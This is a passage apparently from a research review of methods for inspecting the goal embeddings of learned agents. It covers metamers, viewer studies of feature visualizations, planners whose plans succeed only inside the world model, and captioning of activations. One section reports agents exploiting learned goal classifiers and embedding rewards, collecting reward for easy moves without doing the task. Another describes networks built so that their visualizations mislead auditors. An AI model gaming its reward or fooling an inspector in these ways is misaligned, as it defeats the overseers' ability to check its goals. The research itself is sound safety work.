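Changing the encoder helped more than changing the search. Feather and colleagues tested networks trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to their inputs. People recognized these networks' metamers much more often than those of standard networks, though they still recognized late-layer metamers less often than photographs. Adding a smoothness penalty to the search on a standard network gave a smaller improvement.

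Other networks also failed to recognize most late-layer metamers, so much of what an encoder ignores seems to be specific to that encoder. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirms that late-layer metamers of single networks are unrecognizable, but reports recognizable ones when the search matches several networks at once. An inspector who used this method would see only images that match the target in every network, and would miss any state that matches it only in the agent's single encoder.

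Metamers may also represent the accepted set unevenly, as Feather and colleagues acknowledge. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a gradient-free search for images unlike the original. At every layer tested, its images were farther from the original than metamers were. This shows that the choice of search affects how varied the accepted images appear. The gap doesn't measure how much a metamer search misses, though, because the gradient-free search has to preserve only one unit's response, a looser requirement than matching a whole layer.

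### Tests with viewers

Even a recognizable image is useful only if it helps people predict what else the network will respond to. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this with 10 people in one experiment and 23 in another. Participants saw either feature visualizations of a unit in InceptionV1, an image network from 2014, or photographs that strongly activated the unit. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate the unit more.

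Participants did better with photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. Experts had no significant advantage over lay people. Choosing units known for clear visualizations made no significant difference either.

One argument for synthetic images is that they isolate the cause of a unit's response. A photograph of a dog's eye usually shows the rest of the dog, but an optimized image might show only the eye. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this with 323 crowd workers and two experts. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and picked the copy they thought would activate the unit more strongly.

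Synthetic images gave no significant advantage over photographs or a mixture of the two. People who saw no examples did better than chance, and always choosing the copy that left the main object uncovered was right about 63% of the time.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the largest replication, reported in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They used Borowski and colleagues' task to collect more than 130,000 responses on 767 units in nine networks. Photographs helped viewers more than synthetic images did for every network, and newer or larger networks were no easier to understand.

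| Test | With photographs | With synthetic images | With no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, full set of examples | 92% | 82% | Close to 50% |
| Borowski and colleagues, one example | 73% | 65% | Not tested |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021, covered images | 66–67% | 67–68% | 60% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023, easiest version | About 80% | Lower for every network | 50% expected |
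| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023, slightly harder version | Much lower | Close to 50% | 50% expected |

Guessing is right half the time, so these scores overstate what people learned. If a participant knows the answer in a share k of trials and guesses in the rest, the accuracy is

k + (1 − k)/2

An accuracy of 82% then corresponds to knowing the answer in 64% of trials, and 65% corresponds to only 30%.

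The harder version in the 2023 study is the most relevant to coverage. In the easiest version, the two new photographs were the ones that activated the unit most and least in a large collection. For two of the networks, the researchers replaced them with slightly less extreme photographs, from around the 99th percentile, and kept the examples the same. This brought accuracy with synthetic images close to chance, so people had learned to recognize extreme cases but little about the unit's ordinary behavior. Similarly, a viewer might learn to recognize perfect matches to a goal but be unable to judge states near the tolerance, where the designer and the encoder are most likely to disagree.

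Newer visualizations are easier to read. VITAL makes an image whose internal activations follow the same distribution as those of real reference images, instead of maximizing a unit's activation. In a study by Görgün and colleagues, 58 viewers rated its pictures higher than those from earlier methods and described them in words closer to the correct class. A separate image classifier named the right class for 67% of VITAL's ResNet50 pictures, compared with 13% for MACO's and 69% for real photographs.

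This resemblance comes partly from the method, because the reference images for a class are photographs of that class. If every reference photograph of a goal showed the lamp on, VITAL's optimization would favor images with the lamp on. The ratings measure whether people can tell what a picture shows, an easier task than predicting which other images a network would accept. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which extends optimized images to diffusion models, relies on side-by-side inspection because researchers still have no agreed measure of human interpretability.

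### What the best match can guarantee

Visualizations also have a more basic limit that better pictures would not remove. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) asked what a viewer could conclude about a unit from a perfect visualization. They treated the unit as a function f that maps an image to a number between 0 and 1. The viewer sees the images that give the lowest and highest outputs, is told both outputs, and has to predict f for a new image.

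Guessing the midpoint between f's highest and lowest outputs is never wrong by more than half of f's range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for many kinds of function, no method of predicting outputs from the visualization can guarantee a smaller error. For every function f and every prediction method, there is another function of the same kind with an identical visualization, on which the method's largest error is at least half the range. For most of these kinds, the viewer can't even reliably tell whether a new image's output will be closer to the highest or the lowest.

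| What the viewer knows about f | Can predict its value? | Can tell whether it is closer to the highest or lowest? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a neural network trained to minimize its errors | No | No |
| It is made of linear pieces, always increases, or is convex (bowl-shaped) | No | No |
| Its output can change only at a known maximum rate | No | Only if the rate is low |
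| It is a straight-line function of several inputs | No | No |
| It is a straight-line function of one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

A function of two inputs shows why. Let f = a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂, where both inputs range from 0 to 1 and a is an unknown number between 0 and 1. Whatever a is, the lowest output is 0, when both inputs are 0, and the highest is 1, when both are 1, so the visualization is always the same. But when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, the output is a, which could be any number between 0 and 1.

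For a goal embedding, f could be a score that is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for the worst match. If a perfect match shows the lamp on, that is consistent both with an encoder that ignores the lamp and with one under which the same room with the lamp off scores 0.

Knowing how quickly an encoder's output can change gives a limited guarantee. Suppose a change of size d in the image moves the vector by at most k·d. Then every image within ε/k of an exact match must be in the accepted set. With ε = 0.1 and k = 10, that distance is 0.01. If switching off the lamp changes 100 pixel values by 0.5 each, the image moves a distance of 5, so the guarantee doesn't cover the resulting image. It would only if k were 0.02 or less.

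The theorems rule out guarantees, but optimized images can still give useful clues. Borowski and colleagues' participants learned something from synthetic images because the networks in the study were not the worst cases the theorems allow. An inspector with access to the encoder can run a membership check on a photograph of a dark lamp instead of predicting the encoder's response.

Geirhos and colleagues also compared how InceptionV1 processes synthetic images and photographs. In the first two thirds of its layers, the activations for a synthetic image of a class were no more similar to those for photographs of that class than the activations for photographs of unrelated classes were. The similarity rose only in the last third. A synthetic image can still match a goal, because matching depends only on the final vector. But the encoder produces that vector through different intermediate activations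 than it does for the photographs a robot will take, so the synthetic image is a poor guide to how the encoder handles those photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues also built networks whose feature visualizations were unrelated to how the networks processed ordinary images, so an auditor who doesn't trust a network's developer can't rely on this method. They recommend using feature visualizations to suggest hypotheses rather than to confirm them, and always alongside other methods such as examples from real data.

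### Clearer neurons and complete examples

Some of the confusion may have come from researchers' networks and tools. In the 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata revisits InceptionV1. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer, and many concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata argues that flaws in the architecture overloaded the later layers, and that weak tools made them look even less coherent. In a network of the same size, trained on the same data but with ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

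This is a good reason not to generalize from InceptionV1's late layers, which several of the viewer tests used. But Cammarata had to train new versions of the network, and retraining with the original architecture still produced messy late layers. Someone who has to inspect an existing agent can't assume its encoder will be clear. The 2023 viewer study also found that units in newer architectures were no easier to understand, although a crowd worker with a few example pictures has much less to work with than a researcher with modern tools.

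Studies of language models provide further support. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that most neurons respond rarely and have roles that can be described briefly. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled.

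A neuron with one clear role can still respond to inputs that a handful of examples would miss. One of Shone and Dunlap's neurons makes the word "John" more likely both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in unrelated text about who wrote the Gospel of John. Examples about passwords alone would give a coherent but incomplete picture. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and notes that estimates of how many neurons have a single job depend on how many weak responses one counts. Setting a goal's tolerance also requires deciding how many weak matches to count.

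The choice of test inputs matters too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a response to the Goodfire work, testingthewaters (2026) argues that interpretability should help people anticipate behavior in situations outside the training data. A neuron that looks simple on familiar inputs may not look simple on unfamiliar ones, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found when they changed the collection of sentences.

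Readable neurons could still help with completeness in a way that better pictures can't. If an engineer knew that the room encoder's outputs recorded only the block's row and column, they could conclude that the goal ignores the lamp without seeing any examples of a dark room. They would need an accurate account of every output, including weak effects large enough to cross the tolerance. The Goodfire results make such an account look more achievable for image and language models, but they don't show that it's achievable for the encoders that give agents their goals.

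## Planning experiments: what a search for the goal embedding finds

A planning agent tries thousands of action sequences and keeps those that seem to end closest to the goal embedding, so it can reach accepted states that no decoded picture or recording showed. It can also miss the accepted set, because the planner compares the goal with predicted states instead of real ones.

### Planning by latent distance

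The planner that Zhou and colleagues use with DINO-WM is typical. It looks for the action sequence that minimizes

C = ‖ẑ − z‖²

where z is the goal embedding and ẑ is the vector that the world model predicts for the end of the sequence. The search uses the cross-entropy method:

1. Encode an image of the current scene and an image of the goal.
2. Draw many action sequences at random from a bell curve.
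3. Predict the final vector for each sequence and calculate C.
4. Keep the sequences with the lowest C, and refit the bell curve to them.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds.
6. Carry out the first few actions, take a new image and plan again.

A common setting is to try 300 action sequences per round for 30 rounds, keeping the best 30 each time, so each plan requires 9,000 predictions. Zhou and colleagues also tried adjusting the actions by following the gradient of the cost function, as input optimization does with pixels. On a block-pushing task without replanning, this succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 86% for the cross-entropy method.

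Some planners add a tolerance, such as the one in *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models* (2026), which counts the goal as reached once a predicted state comes within ε of the goal embedding. A plan that meets this condition may still fail in the real environment.

### Two ways for a matching plan to fail

Suppose the predicted end of a plan matches the goal, but the designer rejects the result. The world model's prediction may have been wrong, so that the real final state doesn't match the goal. In the room, the planner might predict that the arm will push the block to the center, but the block slips and stops in a corner. Or the real final state may match because the accepted set is too wide, as with the lamp. Encoding the final state shows which of these happened, as with any rollout.

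*PhyLatent* gives an example of each kind of error from Cube, a task in which a robot arm moves a cube to a target. The researchers took failed runs of the world model LeWM, restored the simulator to the moment of a bad decision, and carried out another plan the planner had considered.

| Source of the error | Measure | Chosen plan, which failed | Alternative, which succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Predicted cost | 2.87 | 55.00 |
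| World model | Cost of the state reached | 227.16 | 81.32 |
| Latent distance | Cost of the state reached | 207.37 | 345.24 |
| Latent distance | Cube's distance from its target | 10.00 cm | 1.49 cm |

In the first case, the goal embedding ranked the outcomes correctly, but the prediction reversed their order. In the second, any tolerance loose enough to accept the success would also accept the failure.

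A planner can also fail because it never considers a good plan. Gao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *IMWM*, replaced the learned predictor with the simulator itself, which rules out prediction errors. Success on Cube rose only from 66.2% to 76.8%, and in a two-room maze it fell from 87.7% to 85.5%. In 127 of 139 failed Cube episodes and 86 of 87 failed maze episodes, none of the recorded candidates would have reached the goal. Gao and colleagues blame the search, but latent distance decides which candidates are kept after each round, so a misleading distance could have eliminated good ones.

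### Plans that work only in the prediction

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measure how often a search ends in a plan that succeeds only in the world model. They compare such plans to adversarial examples, which are inputs optimized to fool a network. For example, a classifier might label a mosaic of colored blocks a tabby cat with probability 0.99.

The main test used DINO-WM on a task called Wall, where an agent has to pass through a door into another room. For each of 148 problems, the test ran the search once and carried out the current plan after every round, always from the same starting state. Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30. With a search of 60 rounds, it was 28%. The predicted cost kept falling, but after round 11 the states the agent actually reached moved away from the goal embedding. A goal with a sensible tolerance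 would have rejected many of those states, so the failure came from the world model.

A plan can have a low predicted cost because it is good or because the world model underestimates its cost. Each round of the search keeps the plans with the lowest predicted costs, for either reason. As the search goes on, the remaining differences in predicted cost between plans depend increasingly on the model's errors. On Wall, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two plans carried over to their real costs at round 10, compared with only 44% at round 20.

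To compare planners, Tian and colleagues counted the problems that a planner solved in an earlier round but failed with its final plan. They tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, including a second sampling planner called MPPI. In seven combinations, the final plan failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems the planner had solved, and in the other six it failed on at most 8%.

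| World model and task | Planner | Solved at some round | Lost by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 111 | 68% |
| DINO-WM, Wall | Cross-entropy | 122 | 52% |
| LeWM, Reacher (a two-joint arm) | Cross-entropy | 137 | 47% |
| LeWM, Cube | Cross-entropy | 152 | 16% |
| LeWM, TwoRoom (a two-room maze) | Cross-entropy | 165 | 7% |
| DINO-WM, PushT (block pushing) | Cross-entropy | 46 | 0% |

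The losses on Wall came from a simple inconsistency in the training data. In the images, the agent moves two units per unit of action, but in the stored positions it moves only one. The world model learned both rates, and the search exploited the conflict by choosing actions that were too large. After the model was fine-tuned on corrected positions, the final plan succeeded 82% of the time and only 5% of solved problems were lost, so the 52% is a poor guide to planning in general. Users had no warning of the inconsistency because the model's error on held-out data had looked normal.

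Neither bad data labels nor extreme actions explain every case. On Cube, only 3% of the actions went outside the range of the training data, and forcing all of them into that range left the loss at 16%.

### What an inspector would see

Even a flawless decoder would show the goal achieved at the predicted end of one of these failed plans. Encoding the decoded picture again would also give a match, because the error is the difference between the prediction and what happens when the agent acts. Retrieval would be just as misleading, since the predicted final vectors were as close to the training data as real frames are for all but one of the failed plans on Wall and 95% of those on Cube.

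Tian and colleagues looked for a score that would identify the bad plans. The table gives the probability that each score rates a failed plan as more suspicious than a successful one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect score gives 1.

| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the predicted end to the nearest training example | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
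| Largest planned action | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the training range | 0.63 | 0.56 |

None of these is good enough to approve a plan. This is a problem for decoders added after training, which mostly display predictions. Each decoded prediction needs to appear beside an image of the state actually reached. If a simulator is available, an inspector can get that image by running the plan in it, preferably after several different rounds of the search.

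A low average prediction error doesn't guarantee successful planning either. Min, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* that when LeWM trained without the term that keeps its vectors spread out, the vectors collapsed together and became very easy to predict. Prediction error fell by four orders of magnitude, but success also fell on every task. If an encoder gave every scene the same vector, prediction would be perfect, but every state would satisfy every goal.

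Even in healthy models, a smaller error can harm planning more than a larger one. Min and colleagues split the prediction error into a part shared by all the candidate plans from one starting state and a part that differs between them. The shared part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, correcting only the smaller part gave a better ranking of the plans than correcting only the larger part.

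### Checking a plan against its own prediction

To fix this, Tian and colleagues check whether the planned actions could have produced the predicted states. They train a small network to infer from two consecutive states what the agent did between them. The world models they studied predict one state for every five actions, and many sequences of five actions lead to the same state. For example, moving right by 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 ends in the same place as moving right by 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. The network therefore estimates only the sum of the five actions.

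The penalty r is the squared difference between the planned sum and the estimated sum, averaged over the plan. The planner then minimizes

predicted cost + λr

where λ adjusts each round to keep the two terms on a comparable scale. Suppose a bad plan has a predicted cost of 1, and its actions add up to 5 although its predicted states imply a sum of only 2. Its penalty is 9. A good plan has a predicted cost of 3 and a penalty of 1. The ordinary planner picks the bad plan. With λ = 0.5 the totals are 5.5 and 3.5, so the repaired planner picks the good one. Any λ above 0.25 would be enough.

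On Wall, this raised the success rate of the final plan from 39% to 76%. Stopping the ordinary search at its best round would have given 56%. On Cube, success rose from 64% to 79%. The check added at most 3.1% to planning time in these tests. It did not significantly improve success for the six combinations that had lost few problems, and in one of them success fell from 67% to 52%.

A benchmark that reports only success with replanning could miss the failures of single plans. On Wall, when the agent could make a second plan and each search stopped after 10 rounds, the ordinary planner solved 88% of the problems and the repaired one solved 89%.

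The check can't detect a goal that accepts too many world states, because a plan that puts the block in the center and leaves the lamp off is still consistent with its own prediction.

### When latent distance ranks real outcomes wrongly

Min and colleagues carried out 300 candidate plans from each of 64 starting states per task to separate errors in the predictions from errors in the latent distance. They ranked the plans by the latent distance of their predicted end states, then by that of their actual end states, and compared each ranking with the ranking by physical error. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

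| Task, with LeWM | Ranking by predicted end | Ranking by real end |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.464 | 0.975 |
| PushT | 0.193 | 0.631 |
| Cube | Near 0 | Near 0 |

On Reacher, latent distance was an excellent guide when it didn't depend on the model's predictions. On Cube, it gave almost no information about which plan left the cube closest to its target, for all five types of world model tested. However, the candidate plans came from the last round of a search, which may already have removed the clearly bad ones. Latent distance could still separate good plans from clearly bad ones, which would explain how planners that depend on it solve most Cube problems.

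In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) found a more basic problem in TwoRoom. Across 7,140 pairs of positions, latent distance rose with true distance only at short range.

| True distance, in arena units | Average latent distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.92 |
| 40–60 | 19.68 |
| 60–80 | 20.04 |
| 100–120 | 20.68 |
| 150–300 | 19.93 |

A tolerance of 20 would accept positions at the far end of the arena about as often as positions 60 to 80 units away. For goals 100 steps away, the planner succeeded in 26% of runs, and 26 of the 37 failed runs ended farther from the goal than they started.

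The vectors did contain the agent's position, so Singh kept the encoder and world model and changed only the distance measure. The new measure, learned from recordings, estimated how many steps separate two states. Success on the same goals rose to 98%, although the goal embeddings stayed the same. For positions equally far apart in space, the new measure was 24% larger when a wall stood between them, while the original distance was 4% smaller.

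On the original developers' version of LeWM, the learned measure reached only 34%, while a simpler one based on decoded positions reached 70%. All these results come from one simple environment, with one training run per model. Hu and colleagues changed the encoder instead. Planning improved more consistently when they trained the encoder to make latent distance follow differences in the task's state than when they trained it only to make that state recoverable.

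The goal photograph isn't conclusive evidence either. Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026) found in *Spoofing the Latent State* that a goal image can look unchanged to a person while its embedding points to a different outcome.

### Agents that exploit a learned goal test

Agents that train for a long time on one reward have many chances to find states that are wrongly rewarded as successes. Much of the evidence comes from goal classifiers, networks that estimate the probability that a state counts as success. The agent's reward rises with this probability, so the classifier's output serves the same purpose as latent distance to a goal embedding.

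In *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier to distinguish successful states from states visited by a random policy, then kept it fixed while an agent learned. A simulated four-legged robot that started 3 meters from its goal finished an average of 2.71 meters away in one version of the test and 3.93 in another. These distances don't prove that the classifier accepted the final states, since an uninformative reward could also leave the robot far from its goal. But a trained agent can reach states that a random policy never visits, where the classifier's training didn't determine its output.

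Rewards that compare embeddings have a similar weakness. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied agents whose goal is the embedding of a written instruction. The reward is the cosine similarity between that vector and the vector of the agent's recent behavior. The researchers altered recordings so that they could not satisfy the instruction, for example by reversing them or cutting them off after the first of two tasks, and the scores stayed high. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, agents collected reward for easy moves, such as heading in a certain direction, instead of doing the harder actions. Agents trained with such rewards often did worse than agents rewarded only for exploring.

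*MARVL* (2026) reports that such scores can also fall as an agent approaches its goal, so the same reward can accept bad states and discourage good ones. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a pretrained vision-language model scored a robot's progress on a nut-assembly task. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task.

Fu and colleagues' remedy, VICE, keeps retraining the classifier, using the states the agent reaches as examples of failure. A state that the classifier mistakes for a success soon appears many times among the failures and never among the successes, so its score drops. A real success appears in both groups, so its score drops less. With VICE, the four-legged robot finished about 0.6 meters from its goal.

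In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) also had the robot question a person. At regular intervals, it showed the person the state that the classifier had scored highest since the last question and asked whether it was a success. They chose high-scoring states because only a state that the classifier rates as a success can be wrongly accepted. Asking about the states the classifier was least sure of worked less well. They tested four methods on a real robot arm, with 80 example images of success per task and 10 trials of each trained policy.

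| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | Questions | VICE and questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

The person answered between 25 and 75 questions per task, covering less than 0.5% of the states the robot visited. The shelf had several empty slots, and the robot usually chose the nearest. The designer wanted a wide accepted set here, because a single goal image would have specified only one slot.

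An inspector could use the same rule for a goal embedding by letting the agent run, sorting the states it reached by latent distance, and looking at the closest first. If the lamp was off at the start, photographs of the block in the center with the lamp off would soon appear near the top of the list, even if every decoded picture showed the lamp on. The inspector would need to update the list whenever the policy or the starting conditions changed. Fixing the goal would be harder, because a classifier can't separate states with identical vectors, however many answers it is trained on.

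## Captions: controlled tests and audits of deployed models

A caption can cover many states at once, whereas a photograph or a rollout shows them one at a time. In the room, "block in a corner" covers 200 of the 1,250 states, including ones nobody has photographed. If a caption covered exactly the states a goal embedding accepts, the engineer could approve or reject the goal without looking at examples. The main difficulty is checking whether a caption covers the right set. Most research on this uses language model activations, and only some of the findings concern goals.

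### Matching words to an agent's messages

Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, captioned vectors that agents send to each other. In one game, two simulated cars had to cross an intersection without colliding. Neither could see the other, but each could send a vector of 64 numbers at every step. The cars learned what to send by trial and error, so nobody had given the vectors a meaning. The vectors are messages about the sender's situation, not goals, but putting them into words raises the same problem.

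No one could supply a dictionary, so Andreas and colleagues used records of agents playing with agents and people playing with people. They defined a message's meaning as the belief it gives a listener, meaning the probability of each state s the sender could be in. The best translation of a vector v is the phrase w with the smallest

KL(p(s | v) ‖ p(s | w))

averaged over the contexts in which the message might occur. KL is zero when the two beliefs are identical.

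Suppose an agent in the room sends the same vector whenever the block is in a corner, and the block is equally likely to be in any cell. A listener who receives the vector gives each corner a probability of 1/4. The table compares phrases people might use for the same room.

| Phrase | Cells it covers | KL |
|---|---|---|
| "Corner" | 4 | 0 |
| "Along a wall" | 16 | 1.39 |
| "On the floor" | 25 | 1.83 |
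| "Top left corner" | 1 | Infinite |

The last phrase does worst because it rules out three corners where the agent also sends the vector. This criterion therefore penalizes a caption that is too narrow much more than one that is too broad. That suits inspecting goals, because an overly narrow caption hides accepted states.

Andreas and colleagues show that a phrase chosen to make a listener act correctly can be false. In their example, one language has a word for every shape, while the other can only express "few sides" and "many sides." If the listener has to pull a lever according to the shape's size, the translator may have to call a hexagon few-sided to get the right pull. Matching beliefs avoids this problem, and they prove that in simple games with rewards between 0 and 1, the expected reward falls by at most √(2D) if the average KL divergence is at most D.

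The translations worked well in a game about naming colors and less well for the cars. In the test of the cars' messages, a model of a human listener had to pick which of two situations a message came from. It was right 57% of the time with translated vectors and 77% with messages people had written, compared with 50% for guessing. The method can return only phrases from the recorded games. If none of them fits, it returns the least bad one, just as retrieval returns a nearest neighbor even when nothing satisfies the goal.

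### Captions that name too much or too little

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, also treat a caption as a set, and count its errors in both directions. Precision is the share of things the caption names that really activate the neuron. Recall is the share of things that activate the neuron that the caption names. The same measures apply to a goal. Here are four captions for the goal embedding that accepts all 50 states with the block in the center:

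| Caption | States it names | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Block in the center" | 50 | 100% | 100% |
| "Block in the center, lamp on" | 25 | 100% | 50% |
| "Block in the middle row" | 250 | 20% | 100% |
| "Block in a corner" | 200 | 0% | 0% |

The second caption is the most dangerous, for the same reason as an inner bound that someone mistakes for the whole accepted set.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 neurons from the 0.6% whose descriptions had scored highest in the original project. To measure precision, they had another language model write sentences containing things each description named. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for whatever activated the neuron. Precision averaged 64% and recall averaged 50%. One neuron, described as responding to days of the week, responded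 to "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not to "Thursday" in another, and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. Low recall was also the main weakness of the descriptions that De Schamphelaere and colleagues based on generated texts.

The original scores did not reflect these errors because each was based on only ten excerpts, five that strongly activated the neuron and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000," but its caption is "the years 2000 and 2001," so half of what the caption names is wrong. If one excerpt in a thousand mentions 2001, the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts mentions it is about 0.5%.

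An inspector can avoid this blind spot by generating test states from the caption, encoding them, and checking whether the goal accepts them. This measures the caption's precision but not its recall, which depends on the accepted states that the caption leaves out.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues also tested whether the neurons influence the model's output. For example, they would run the model on "The year after 2023 is" but set a neuron to the value it has when the year is 2000. If the model uses that neuron to represent the year, the answer should change to 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 descriptions had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. A caption of a goal embedding could similarly describe something the vector contains but that doesn't affect the policy's actions.

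Some captions are too vague to score. More than 30% of the GPT-4 descriptions contain "related to," and one reads "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s," which leaves it unclear whether 1995 counts. The caption "block near the center" would be just as unclear about the diagonal cells. Huang, Geiger and colleagues suggest that explanations might be better written in a programming language. The query bits that Vélez García and colleagues added to goals are precise in that way for named variables.

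### Natural language autoencoders

A newer method captions a whole vector and measures how much of it the words preserve. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed it at Anthropic for the company's Claude models. It uses two networks that start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into a caption, and the reconstructor turns the caption back into an activation. Training repeats four steps:

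1. Run the original model on a passage of text, record its activation h at one token, and scale h to length 1.
2. Insert h into the verbalizer's prompt in place of a word. The verbalizer writes a caption c of up to about 500 tokens.
3. Give the reconstructor the caption but not the activation. It outputs a vector R(c).
4. Adjust both networks to reduce the reconstruction loss, ‖h − R(c)‖².

The original model stays frozen. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller loss. A verbalizer writes about the activation, whereas a MAEM searches for a text that would itself produce it.

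Without preparation, the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads many passages and lists what a language model would probably be attending to at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce these lists from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce activations from the lists. They acknowledge that this builds unknown biases into the captions.

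They report the quality of reconstruction as the share of variance explained:

1 − (average loss) / (average loss from always guessing the mean activation)

The warm start typically reaches a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and full training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Paraphrasing the captions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, which suggests that it does not depend much on a private code between the two networks, although in principle it could.

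A caption can give a good reconstruction and still contain false claims, because the loss depends on the caption as a whole. Suppose a lamp is on half the time and accounts for 1% of the variance in an encoder's vectors, and the reconstructor treats every caption as true. Compared with captions that give the lamp's state correctly, captions that leave it out lower the score by 0.01. Captions that get it wrong every time lower the score by 0.04, because the error is twice as large and the loss squares it. A score of 0.80 would then fall to 0.76, which still looks good.

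When the encoder ignores the lamp, "block in the center" and "block in the center, lamp on" describe the same vector, and a reconstructor can learn to return that vector for both. The loss therefore can't penalize the verbalizer for adding a condition that the goal doesn't impose, and the caption with 50% recall could get a perfect score.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured false claims by running the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. A smaller model extracted each caption's checkable claims about the passage and judged whether the passage supported them. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about specifics. For example, one caption for a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that did not appear in the passage. False claims were common and stayed about as common throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

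Deleting a true claim from a caption generally hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. Repetition was a more practical signal of truth. A claim in the caption for a passage's last token was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the captions for the tokens just before it.

These findings are discouraging for captioning goal embeddings, because goals often depend on specifics. A caption is more likely to get the theme right, such as "a block on a floor", than details such as the block's cell or the lamp's setting. Repetition is also harder to use, because a goal embedding is usually a single vector with no neighboring tokens. An inspector could caption the embeddings of several photographs of the same goal. This would help expose random inventions, but not details that all the photographs share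 or that the verbalizer tends to assume.

### The describer's own knowledge

A language model has learned a lot about the world, so it may be able to write a plausible caption using very little information from the vector. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a language model to answer questions about activations, and found that it could uncover hidden instructions and recall facts about things mentioned in the text. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) asked whether such answers depend on the activations.

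The first test reused questions from earlier tests, such as what currency a country uses. A describer trained with the LatentQA data read the activations of Llama 3, a language model, and answered 64% of them correctly on average. Llama 3 also scored 64% when it received the original text and no activations. A good score on these questions is therefore no evidence that a describer has found anything beyond the input text.

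Li and colleagues then trained target models on biographies of invented people, so that the target models would learn facts the describer had not. Each biography gave a person's country, favorite food and four other attributes.

| Facts the target model learned | Trained describer's accuracy on country |
|---|---|
| Real countries that fit the people's names | 72% |
| The same countries, shuffled among the people | 3% |
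| Invented countries | 0% |

When the facts were shuffled, the describer's answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones the target had learned, so it was apparently guessing from the names. When the facts were invented, it scored 0% on all six attributes.

That last test is difficult because a describer is unlikely to name a country it has never encountered. In a larger version, Li and colleagues trained the describer as well as the target on the invented facts, and the describer's accuracy rose to between 15% and 33%, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so guessing could explain part of this. A simple classifier trained on the activations reached 18% to 38%, so the activations may have contained little information about these people. The reverse test gives stronger evidence that the describer draws on its own training. When the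 describer was trained on the invented facts and the target wasn't, the describer gave the invented answer 12% to 45% of the time. A describer that reported only what the target had learned would have scored zero.

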